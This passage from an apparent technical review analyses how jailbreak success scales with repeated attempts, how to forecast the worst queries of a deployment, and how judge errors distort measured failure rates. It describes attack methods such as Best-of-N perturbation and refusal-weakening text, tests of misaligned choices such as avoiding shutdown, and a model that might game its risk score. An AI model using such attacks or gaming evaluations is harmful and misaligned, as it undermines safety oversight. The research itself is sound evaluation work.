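The power law requires some queries with vulnerabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute and MIT, worked out what happens when there are none. For large N, they find

1 − ASR ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to α, C is a constant, and μ depends on the safest query. If that query gives a safe answer with probability s, then μ = −ln(s), which is nearly equal to the query's vulnerability when that vulnerability is small. If some queries are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If even the safest query fails once in 1,000 attempts, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor then starts to matter at around 1,000 attempts, and by 5,000 the unbroken share is about 150 times smaller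 than under the power law alone.

Halder and colleagues derive both patterns from a simplified model of text generation borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. They also tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they sent plain requests repeatedly, attack success grew slowly, at a polynomial rate. Adding text designed to weaken refusals made the growth exponential for models such as Llama-3-8B because, they explain, even the safest prompts then kept some chance of an unsafe answer. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack. The results agree with the theory qualitatively, and their code could not measure unbroken shares below about 0.1%.

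Under exponential growth, the result of the simple inversion approaches μ, the vulnerability of the hardest query in the set, instead of the average vulnerability as the number of attempts N increases.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the explanation for the crossover. A test set has a finite number of queries, so after enough attempts only the hardest one is likely to remain unbroken. The curve then follows that query's chance of surviving, which always falls exponentially. With 400 queries and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened after about 100 attempts. Before that, the power-law exponent rose steadily instead of staying constant. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant queries. Fitted to at most 100 varied versions of each query, his model predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 versions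 to within a factor of about 1.2 for two Qwen models. For SABER's Beta distribution, the factors were 1.7 and 1.9.

Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the request, which a chatbot user couldn't do, and the models he tested had at most 9 billion parameters. In a human check, only 14% of the answers his main judge flagged for the smaller Qwen model were harmful, though the forecasts held up with a stricter judge. His results still make it risky to extend SABER's curve far beyond the 1,000 attempts at which Feng, Liu and colleagues tested it.

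### Working back to one attempt

SABER's tests all extrapolate from few attempts to many. Its input already contains the single-attempt rate, which is total successes divided by total attempts. An outsider with only published ASRs has to infer that rate from success after many attempts, and needs at least two ASRs to determine both α and β.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a small test of this. A Beta distribution that matches The Decoder's figures for 10 and 100 attempts has an average of about 7.6%, whereas the measured single-attempt rate was 4.7%. The Beta estimate is closer to the measured rate than the 1.0% from inverting the 100-attempt figure, but further off than the 4.0% from inverting the 10-attempt figure.

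More attempts per query don't improve an estimate of the single-attempt rate, because that rate depends mostly on the most vulnerable queries, which break early. A query that breaks on 10% of attempts and one that breaks on every attempt will both almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts, so the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 attempts can't distinguish them. It is a good measure of the proportion of very resistant queries, but these contribute almost nothing to the single-attempt rate. The result of the first attempt on each query is much more useful, and a red team that records how many attempts each success took already has it.

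Even an exact estimate from many attempts would give only the single-attempt rate on the attacker's queries, in the form the attacker sent them. When Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once without changes, it complied with 0.6% of them, or one request out of 159. On GPT-4o, randomly changing the requests gave an attack success rate of 56% within 500 attempts, about 22 times the rate from repeating the plain request. A single-attempt rate estimated from the changed requests therefore doesn't apply to the same requests in plain wording, let alone to a request for help with a spreadsheet.

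Feng, Liu and colleagues warn that α and β describe the chosen set of queries and may change with it. Converting the result to ordinary use would require reweighting by how common each kind of input is, and forecasting the worst result from many different queries is a separate problem from forecasting the result of repeating one. They extend SABER to mixed traffic, in which a fixed share of prompts is harmful and the rest are benign, but the extension assumes without testing that benign prompts never produce a failure.

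## Forecasting the worst queries of a large deployment from a small sample

SABER forecasts what happens when someone repeats the same request many times. But a deployed model receives many different queries, and much of the danger may lie in a few that it answers badly far more often than the rest. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method that uses a sample hundreds of times smaller than the deployment to forecast how dangerous those few will be. The method can work even if no query in the sample has produced a failure, because it uses each query's elicitation probability instead of a count of failures.

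### A line through the ten riskiest queries

The method has five steps:

1. Draw m queries (100 to 1,000 in most of the experiments) and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. The highest counts as roughly 1 in m, the next as 2 in m, and so on.
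4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Higher scores are rarer, so a is negative.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

Because of the double logarithm, ψ grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a line can rise forever without giving a probability above 1.

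Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Putting it into the line gives

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

and since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has log n − b instead, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, restate the method with the correct sign. Converting the score back into a probability p(n) gives

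−log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is below 1 because a is negative.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of 0.001. Their values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 0.75. The next three values are 5.18, 3.89 and 2.91, which give the riskiest query a forecast probability of about 0.006 among 10,000 queries, 0.02 among 100,000 and 0.05 among a million. The line has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. With the printed sign, the formula would give the 1-in-100 query a probability of 97% instead of the measured 0.01%, so the sign error is probably only in the text, not in the code behind the results.

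### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory describes the largest value in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes the average. For a wide range of starting distributions, the sample's maximum, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of only three types of distribution as the sample grows. The type depends on whether high values thin out slowly, like a power law (a heavy tail), thin out exponentially, or stop at a ceiling.

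Jones and colleagues assume the exponential case, whose maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. In an exponential tail, each further step in score cuts the share of queries by the same factor. If one in ten of the queries that score above 3 also score above 4, then one in ten of those score above 5. A constant factor is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Gumbel distribution itself shows the same thing. With location μ and scale β, the share above a score x is

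S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

For large x, the inner term ε is tiny, so 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε and log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β. The line's slope a is therefore −1/β.

The theory does not determine which of the three types a language model's scores follow. Jones and colleagues argue for the exponential type by analogy with training. As developers spend more compute on training, the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect it to follow a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for trusting it depends on the experiments.

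### Three forecasts from one line

Here p(n) is the forecast of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The same line gives the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. That share is 1/n, where n is the number of queries at which p(n) equals the threshold. In the example, about one query in 800,000 would have an elicitation probability above 5%.

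The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. To estimate it, the evaluator simulates a deployment and gives each query a random rank. If the rank falls within the range the sample covers, the evaluator assigns the query the measured probability for that rank. For rarer ranks, the evaluator uses the value on the line.

If the line in the example held for all queries, not just the riskiest, the average elicitation probability would be about 8 in a million. A deployment of 100,000 queries would then have a 54% chance of at least one failure, although its riskiest query would fail only about 2% of the time. If the queries were a random sample of ordinary messages, that average would be the natural failure rate. About 40% of that rate would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 would miss most of them.

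### Tests on dangerous instructions

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues wrote one question about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful but not to refuse turned each question into 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

Sampling enough answers to measure every elicitation probability would have taken a lot of compute. In most tests, the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This takes a single run of the model per query. They split the prompts into separate evaluation and deployment sets so they could compare each forecast with the true value.

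The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The log-normal fit is a simpler method that uses the mean and spread of all the scores in the sample.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
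| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but the errors varied widely. 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The error fell from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The log-normal fit barely improved with more data.

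The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But the Gumbel-tail forecasts were usually too high, whereas an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time.

The gap between the methods was much wider for behaviour frequency. The researchers used the probability of one informative word in the harmful sentence, given the words before it, and made forecasts only when fewer than 1 in m of the sampled queries exceeded the threshold. A small error in probability becomes a large error in frequency, because in the worked example, multiplying the number of queries by ten raises the forecast only from 2% to 5%. Averaging the forecasts from many random samples halved the Gumbel-tail method's error, so much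 of the error came from the chance selection of queries, and a developer would normally have only one sample.

The aggregate-risk forecasts extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000. They confirmed that a deployment can be likely to produce the harmful sentence at least once even when no single query is likely to produce it.

### Fixed sentences and real answers

The probability of a fixed sentence is a poor proxy for the probability of harm, because it excludes answers that give the same information in a different order and do just as much damage. A forecast could therefore be accurate for the sentence but far too low for harmful answers in general. The keyword probability is higher, but it applies only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

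A smaller experiment used real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers per prompt where harmful answers were scarce. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained the keyword, so a refusal that mentioned the keyword would also count. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47, a factor of about 3, when they instead assumed that the riskiest query in the deployment would be no worse than the riskiest one in the sample.

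These forecasts were easier than the earlier ones because they covered at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred answers. When no sampled query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the deployment did, the method predicted such a query 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how often it predicted one when the deployment had none.

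### Misaligned choices and red-team budgets

The experiment closest to ordinary use involved no attacker. Some roles businesses give a model in its system prompt might make bad behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 tones. They combined these prompts with 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's own data elsewhere. Each question offered one misaligned action and one acceptable one, and the elicitation probability was the probability that the tested model chose the misaligned one.

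The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Many of these questions were easy to forecast because some system prompt in the sample had already made the misaligned choice more likely than not. On the other questions, the errors were 14 points for the Gumbel-tail method and 18 for the log-normal fit, a much smaller advantage. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the Gumbel-tail method was slightly worse than the log-normal fit when error was measured in percentage points and slightly better when it was measured in powers of ten. The researchers also caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended conversations.

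The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. In this test, the team wanted the most effective prompt and could generate many prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 settings, choosing by the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially when extrapolating to much larger numbers of queries. This matters here because one option always involves many more queries than the other.

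### How much ten points can show

Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of this upward bias. The method treats the highest of m scores as a 1-in-m score, but its true rarity varies between samples and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that on average. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast. If the tail is exponential and the deployment is 100 times larger than the sample, the average forecast equals the expected worst score for a deployment with 4.6 times as many queries. In the worked example, this bias would roughly double the forecast probability.

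They derive corrections that remove this bias exactly when the tail is exponential, but a fit to ten scores is still noisy. In one of their settings, no reasonable method using only those ten scores could reduce the average squared error by more than about half. Using more scores means lowering the cut-off, and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the problem with this for this type of estimate in general. A lower cut-off gives more data, but the data may come from a range where the theory's approximation doesn't yet hold.

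Ten scores also can't show whether the tail is exponential. The tail index describes its shape, and is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with a ceiling. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard formula for the index's standard error to plan sample sizes. By that formula, an index estimated to be near zero from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3. In the worked example, tails with an index of 0.3 or −0.3 can pass through the same two measured points as the straight line. At a million queries, the heavy tail gives a worst-query risk of 88% and the one with a ceiling gives 0.5%, compared with 5% for the straight line.

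Zhou's own experiment shows how misleading small samples can be. He compared a small Qwen model with and without noise added to its inputs, scoring the toxicity of one answer per prompt. With 2,000 prompts, of which the top 100 determined the estimate, the noise seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit to the smaller sample.

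The forecast also depends on the scale. Zhou found roughly exponential tails in four models after converting toxicity scores s to the logit scale, log(s ÷ (1 − s)). This supports Jones and colleagues only indirectly, because Zhou studied the toxicity of individual answers, and Jones and colleagues use a different scale for elicitation probabilities. In the worked example, a straight line through the two points on the logit scale would give a worst-query risk of 50% at a million queries instead of 5%.

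The longest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered 900 times as many queries as the sample, because they had to measure the true values. They argue that a forecast for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a billion queries is a million times as many as 1,000, and their experiments give no direct evidence that the line stays straight that far.

### Dangerous queries missing from the sample

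Even a perfect fit describes only the kinds of query in the sample. The model described earlier, for example, fails only on questions about mixing two medicines, which make up one message in 10,000. A deployment of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of these questions, but a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. If the sample contains none, every measured elicitation probability is zero and there is no line to fit.

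Schwarzer and Niekum studied this problem by giving a small Qwen model a secret password and sending it prompts designed to extract the password. Only 0.32% of the prompts contained optimised attacks, so a sample of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The highest leak probability forecast from the sample was often far too low. They chose this task partly because repeating the original experiment on hazardous materials would have required releasing material that could be misused.

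They also tested the method on prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from the public WildChat collection and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

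This is the strongest evidence against the method on natural prompts, but it was a hard test. Each sample had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of it and may not have been far enough into the tail. In another analysis, which used the smallest Qwen model and a slightly wider set of flagged prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst score among ten times as many prompts as they had sampled. The forecasts were on average too low from samples of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores have an upper limit that the samples did not reach, but could not confirm it. Because the errors went in both directions, no fixed safety margin would correct the forecasts.

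They propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest queries fall closer to the line, while limiting changes that would make it more dangerous. On new passwords, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest probability of a leak. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about 3. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, so they recommend checking the model with other measurements too.

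All of these forecasts also require evaluation and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. Two new queries in every 100,000 could determine the whole deployment's worst-query risk while hardly changing an average.

### Forecasts from red-team queries

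In the main experiments of Jones and colleagues, the "deployment" was a larger batch of prompts from the same red-team model. The forecasts are useful to a red team because they estimate how effective its best prompt would be if it wrote 90,000 prompts instead of 900. They do not measure how often the target model fails when people ask for help with a letter. They are also limited as forecasts of real attacks, because the red-team model wrote each prompt independently, whereas attackers can revise theirs after seeing the target's answers. Prompts that a program has optimised against the target are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the theory behind the extrapolation doesn't apply to them.

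Suppose the 1,000 queries in the worked example came from a red team, and similar queries make up one in 100,000 messages in ordinary use. A billion messages would contain about 10,000 such queries, so the forecast for the worst one is 0.6%. An evaluator who extended the red-team line to a billion queries would wrongly get 29%. Neither forecast covers the rest of the traffic. Finding the share of similar queries would require a sample of real messages, as reweighting does.

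Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the evaluation queries from past usage or a small beta test, which would make the forecast apply to ordinary use as long as usage stays the same. The elicitation probabilities would then be hard to measure, because the method needs ten queries with measurable probabilities, and 100 answers to most ordinary messages would contain no failures. Estimates that take less computation, which Angell and colleagues used to forecast the risk of unseen paraphrases, could help. Parulekar and Liu propose their own estimates as another input to these forecasts. Neither team has tried this on ordinary traffic.

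Jones and colleagues also propose continuing the measurements after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and refit the line as messages arrive, to forecast how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. Because the sample would come from real traffic, it would reflect changes in how people use the model. It would also grow large enough to include some rare kinds of query that a pre-release sample misses, although the model would already be answering them by then.

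## Judge errors and the strength of evidence in a red-team result

All the methods so far rely on a judge to decide whether an answer is a failure. A red team can tolerate a judge that is wrong fairly often, because many of the answers the team collects are real failures. In ordinary use, where only one answer in 100,000 may be a failure, the same judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures by a hundred to one.

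### False alarms at low rates

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Together they determine the rate it reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to the failure rates of language models:

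true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, the measured rate would be 27%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the natural failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the same judge would flag about 1 in 1,000 answers, and more than 99% of the flagged answers would be harmless. A developer who halved the natural rate would see flags fall from about 1,009 per million answers to about 1,004. For false positives to add less than 10% of the natural rate to the estimate, the false-positive rate would have to be below one in a million.

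The correction doesn't solve the problem, because it requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. To get a standard error of half the natural rate, people would have to label about 40 million harmless answers. A random sample of that size would contain about 400 real failures, so they could count those directly without using the judge. With fewer labels, the corrected rate can come out negative. This happened in three of four cases for one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the judge's error rate was estimated from only three labelled examples.

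Practitioners run into the same problem even when failures are much more common. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models can detect manipulative answers, and found that the share of flags that were correct fell sharply when 5% of the answers were manipulative. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated judges at the education company MagicSchool, and reports that even a 1% false-positive rate hides the real failures among false flags and gives reviewers more flags than they can handle.

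*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) has the numbers needed to compare the two uses of a judge. The researchers applied eight judges to the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given under a jailbreaking attack. One researcher also labelled every answer and found 48 successes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, and its last column assumes that their false-positive rates would stay the same in ordinary use.

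| Judge | Successes flagged (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged (of 992) | Reported ASR | Reported rate if the true rate were 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Each reported ASR is within a factor of 1.5 of the human figure, but the reported natural rates would be 600 to 4,500 times too high. The false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary messages, since many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Most of the answers it flagged were harmless, but its ASR makes it look more accurate than it is because missed successes partly offset the false alarms.

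An easier remedy is to have people check only the flagged answers. In a million ordinary answers with a natural failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the 90%-sensitive judge would flag about 1,009 for people to read, including 9 of the 10 real failures. Dividing the 9 by 0.9 would give the true count of 10. Checking by hand removes the false alarms, but the correction still requires knowing the judge's sensitivity, which is hard to measure on natural failures because there are so few. It could be measured on red-team failures instead, provided that the judge recognises both kinds equally well.

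Low sensitivity can also make a finding of no failures meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for customer-transaction agents that detected only about 20% of known failure patterns. If a judge's sensitivity is known to be 20%, finding no failures in 3,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for a perfect judge. If no one has measured the judge's sensitivity against human labels, a reported rate of zero gives no upper bound.

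### An audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the kind of text that attacks produce. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods that ranged from plain repeated requests to optimised gibberish. They screened the answers with the StrongREJECT judge, then had people check 6,642 of the answers it had flagged as harmful. These labellers scored each answer's compliance from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

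The paper counts 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. It prints the two percentages the other way round, but also says low scores were the most common, which fits these counts. Angell and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge to estimate how often rare harmful answers occur, so some of the failures they counted may be false alarms too.

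The researchers then tested four other judges on a set of 2,746 labelled answers, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's. Changing the score at which a judge flags an answer didn't help much, and neither did averaging several judges. On some requests, almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

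These results don't mean that safety judges guess at random on all answers, because the test included only answers that one judge had already flagged. It left out the plain refusals that make up most attack results and are easy to classify. The test also can't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed, or what share of all harmless answers it flagged. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, which included unflagged answers, all eight judges classed 918 of the 1,040 answers as failed attacks and disagreed on only 112. But those 112 included 39 of the 48 real successes, so the judges were much less reliable on successful attacks than on failed ones.

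Judge errors can change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N keeps varying a request until a judge flags an answer, which gives the judge thousands of chances to flag one wrongly. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flags that were correct. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Their correction can't be applied unchanged to ordinary traffic, where real failures are rarer and a much smaller share of flags would therefore be correct.

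### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix that mismatch, nor would it fix a comparison between the best of 392 answers and a single answer. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each ASR to measure its quantity accurately.

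Test prompts can fail to meet the second condition before a judge sees any answers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on these prompts may show only that the model answers harmless questions.

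A judge can also make equally safe models look different. In one example, attacks on two models succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen, for instance, if the judge counted 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Wan and colleagues observed something similar in real data. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, OpenAI Moderation rated it as less vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference.

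An evaluator can't safely measure a judge's errors on one model or dataset and use them to correct results from another. Doing so assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. Moving from attack results to ordinary use is a particularly large change, since the requests, the answers and the failures may all differ. Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) and a natural failure rate would estimate different quantities.

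Comparisons between models also depend on the definition of failure. In Broadwater's tests, Gemma had about 4 times as many projected incidents as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted, 11 times as many when failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 times as many when incoherent answers were added. Gemma failed to refuse in 14% of its answers but was never incoherent, while GPT-OSS was incoherent in 6% and rarely failed to refuse. On a standard test with three answers per prompt, the two models scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989.

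Broadwater counted any response to a harmful request as a failure unless it explicitly refused, even if the answer was safe or academic. A company worried about dangerous instructions would want the rate of harmful answers, while one that requires explicit refusals would want the overall failure rate. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Broadwater checked 100 of its decisions by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the judge's error rate could be as high as 3%, more than twice the rate of harmful answers Broadwater reported for GPT-OSS.

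### How far a clean result should move belief

Suppose that the judge is perfect and a test finds no failures. Kaur calculates how much this should change an evaluator's mind, using two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is risky and fails at a rate h. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate, c × h. The evaluator starts with some odds that the model is risky and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a risky model divided by its probability for an acceptable one. For n independent tests without a failure, this ratio is

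Λ = [(1 − h) ÷ (1 − c·h)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·h·(1 − c))

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a risky model unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 makes them ten times lower. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest change in the odds that any single result could produce within a given testing budget, with separate ceilings for evidence of safety and evidence of risk. A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety that a fixed set of prompts can provide, so the formula gives the safety ceiling directly. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise that ceiling.

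With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a risky rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate half as high, Λ is 0.77. An evaluator who started at even odds would still think there was a 43% chance that the model was risky. To multiply the odds by some smaller target ratio τ, the evaluator needs about

n = ln(1/τ) ÷ [h · (1 − c)]

Kaur's figures for c = 0.5 are:

| Failure rate of a risky model | Clean tests to halve the odds | To make them 10 times lower | To make them 100 times lower |
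|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The strength of evidence needed to release a model depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the evaluator should release it only after the evidence lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100.

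If N is the largest number of tests an evaluator can afford, the same formula gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean result can reach the target:

h_min ≈ ln(1/τ) ÷ [N · (1 − c)]

With 100,000 clean tests, the modest target of halving the odds can be met only for failure rates of about 1 in 72,000 or higher. For a failure rate of one in a million, halving the odds would take about 1.4 million clean tests. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks to study failures this rare and rely on other evidence.

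The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, though, and the cost of generating answers may not be the main constraint. Broadwater puts the cost of generating and judging 11,250 answers from a small model at about $0.95. At five times that price, 1.4 million answers would cost around $600. Large models and long tasks cost far more, but even with a small model, the evaluator would need enough prompts that differ sufficiently from each other and a judge with almost no false positives. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a judge would flag about 1,400 of the 1.4 million answers even if the model never failed, so the evaluator would never get a result with no flagged answers.

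Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and c = 0.5, the two are equally strong evidence if a risky model would fail 0.13% of the time. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate and weaker above it. If a risky model would fail 1% of the time, it should produce about five failures in 520 tests, so seeing only one is also evidence of safety. One failure lowers the odds that the model is risky by a factor of about seven, compared with 14 for a clean result.

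Kaur audited eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of finding no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, AdvBench would still find no failures 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT 73%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than any of the suites has: about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

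The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the failure rates, so it provides little evidence about the suites' quality. One suite, XSTest, uses safe prompts to measure unnecessary refusals, and another, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur separately compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user messages. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. A clean result on these prompts therefore gives no bound on failures in ordinary use without a further assumption about how benchmark results relate to ordinary use.

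### Attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur extends the calculation to red teaming by replacing the two failure rates with the attack's success rate on an unsafe model, q₁, and on a safe one, q₀. The likelihood ratio for n failed attacks is then

Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on an unsafe model and 0.1% of the time on a safe one. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the odds shift about 150-fold towards the model being safe. One success in 100 would shift them about threefold towards safe, because an unsafe model would give five on average. Two successes would shift them about 18-fold towards unsafe. With the earlier judge, which has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, 100 attacks without a flag would shift the odds about 90-fold towards safe, instead of 150-fold. The judge's errors matter much less here than for a natural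 rate of 1 in 100,000.

An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its ASR. If it succeeds 90% of the time on both, Λ is exactly 1 whether the attack succeeds or fails. In another of Kaur's invented examples, five failed campaigns with success rates of 90% and 85% on the two models provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the ASR.

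To estimate q₁, a red team has to run its attack on a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the attack's success rate on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If q₀ is uncertain, the cautious choice is to use the highest plausible value, which makes the result weaker evidence.

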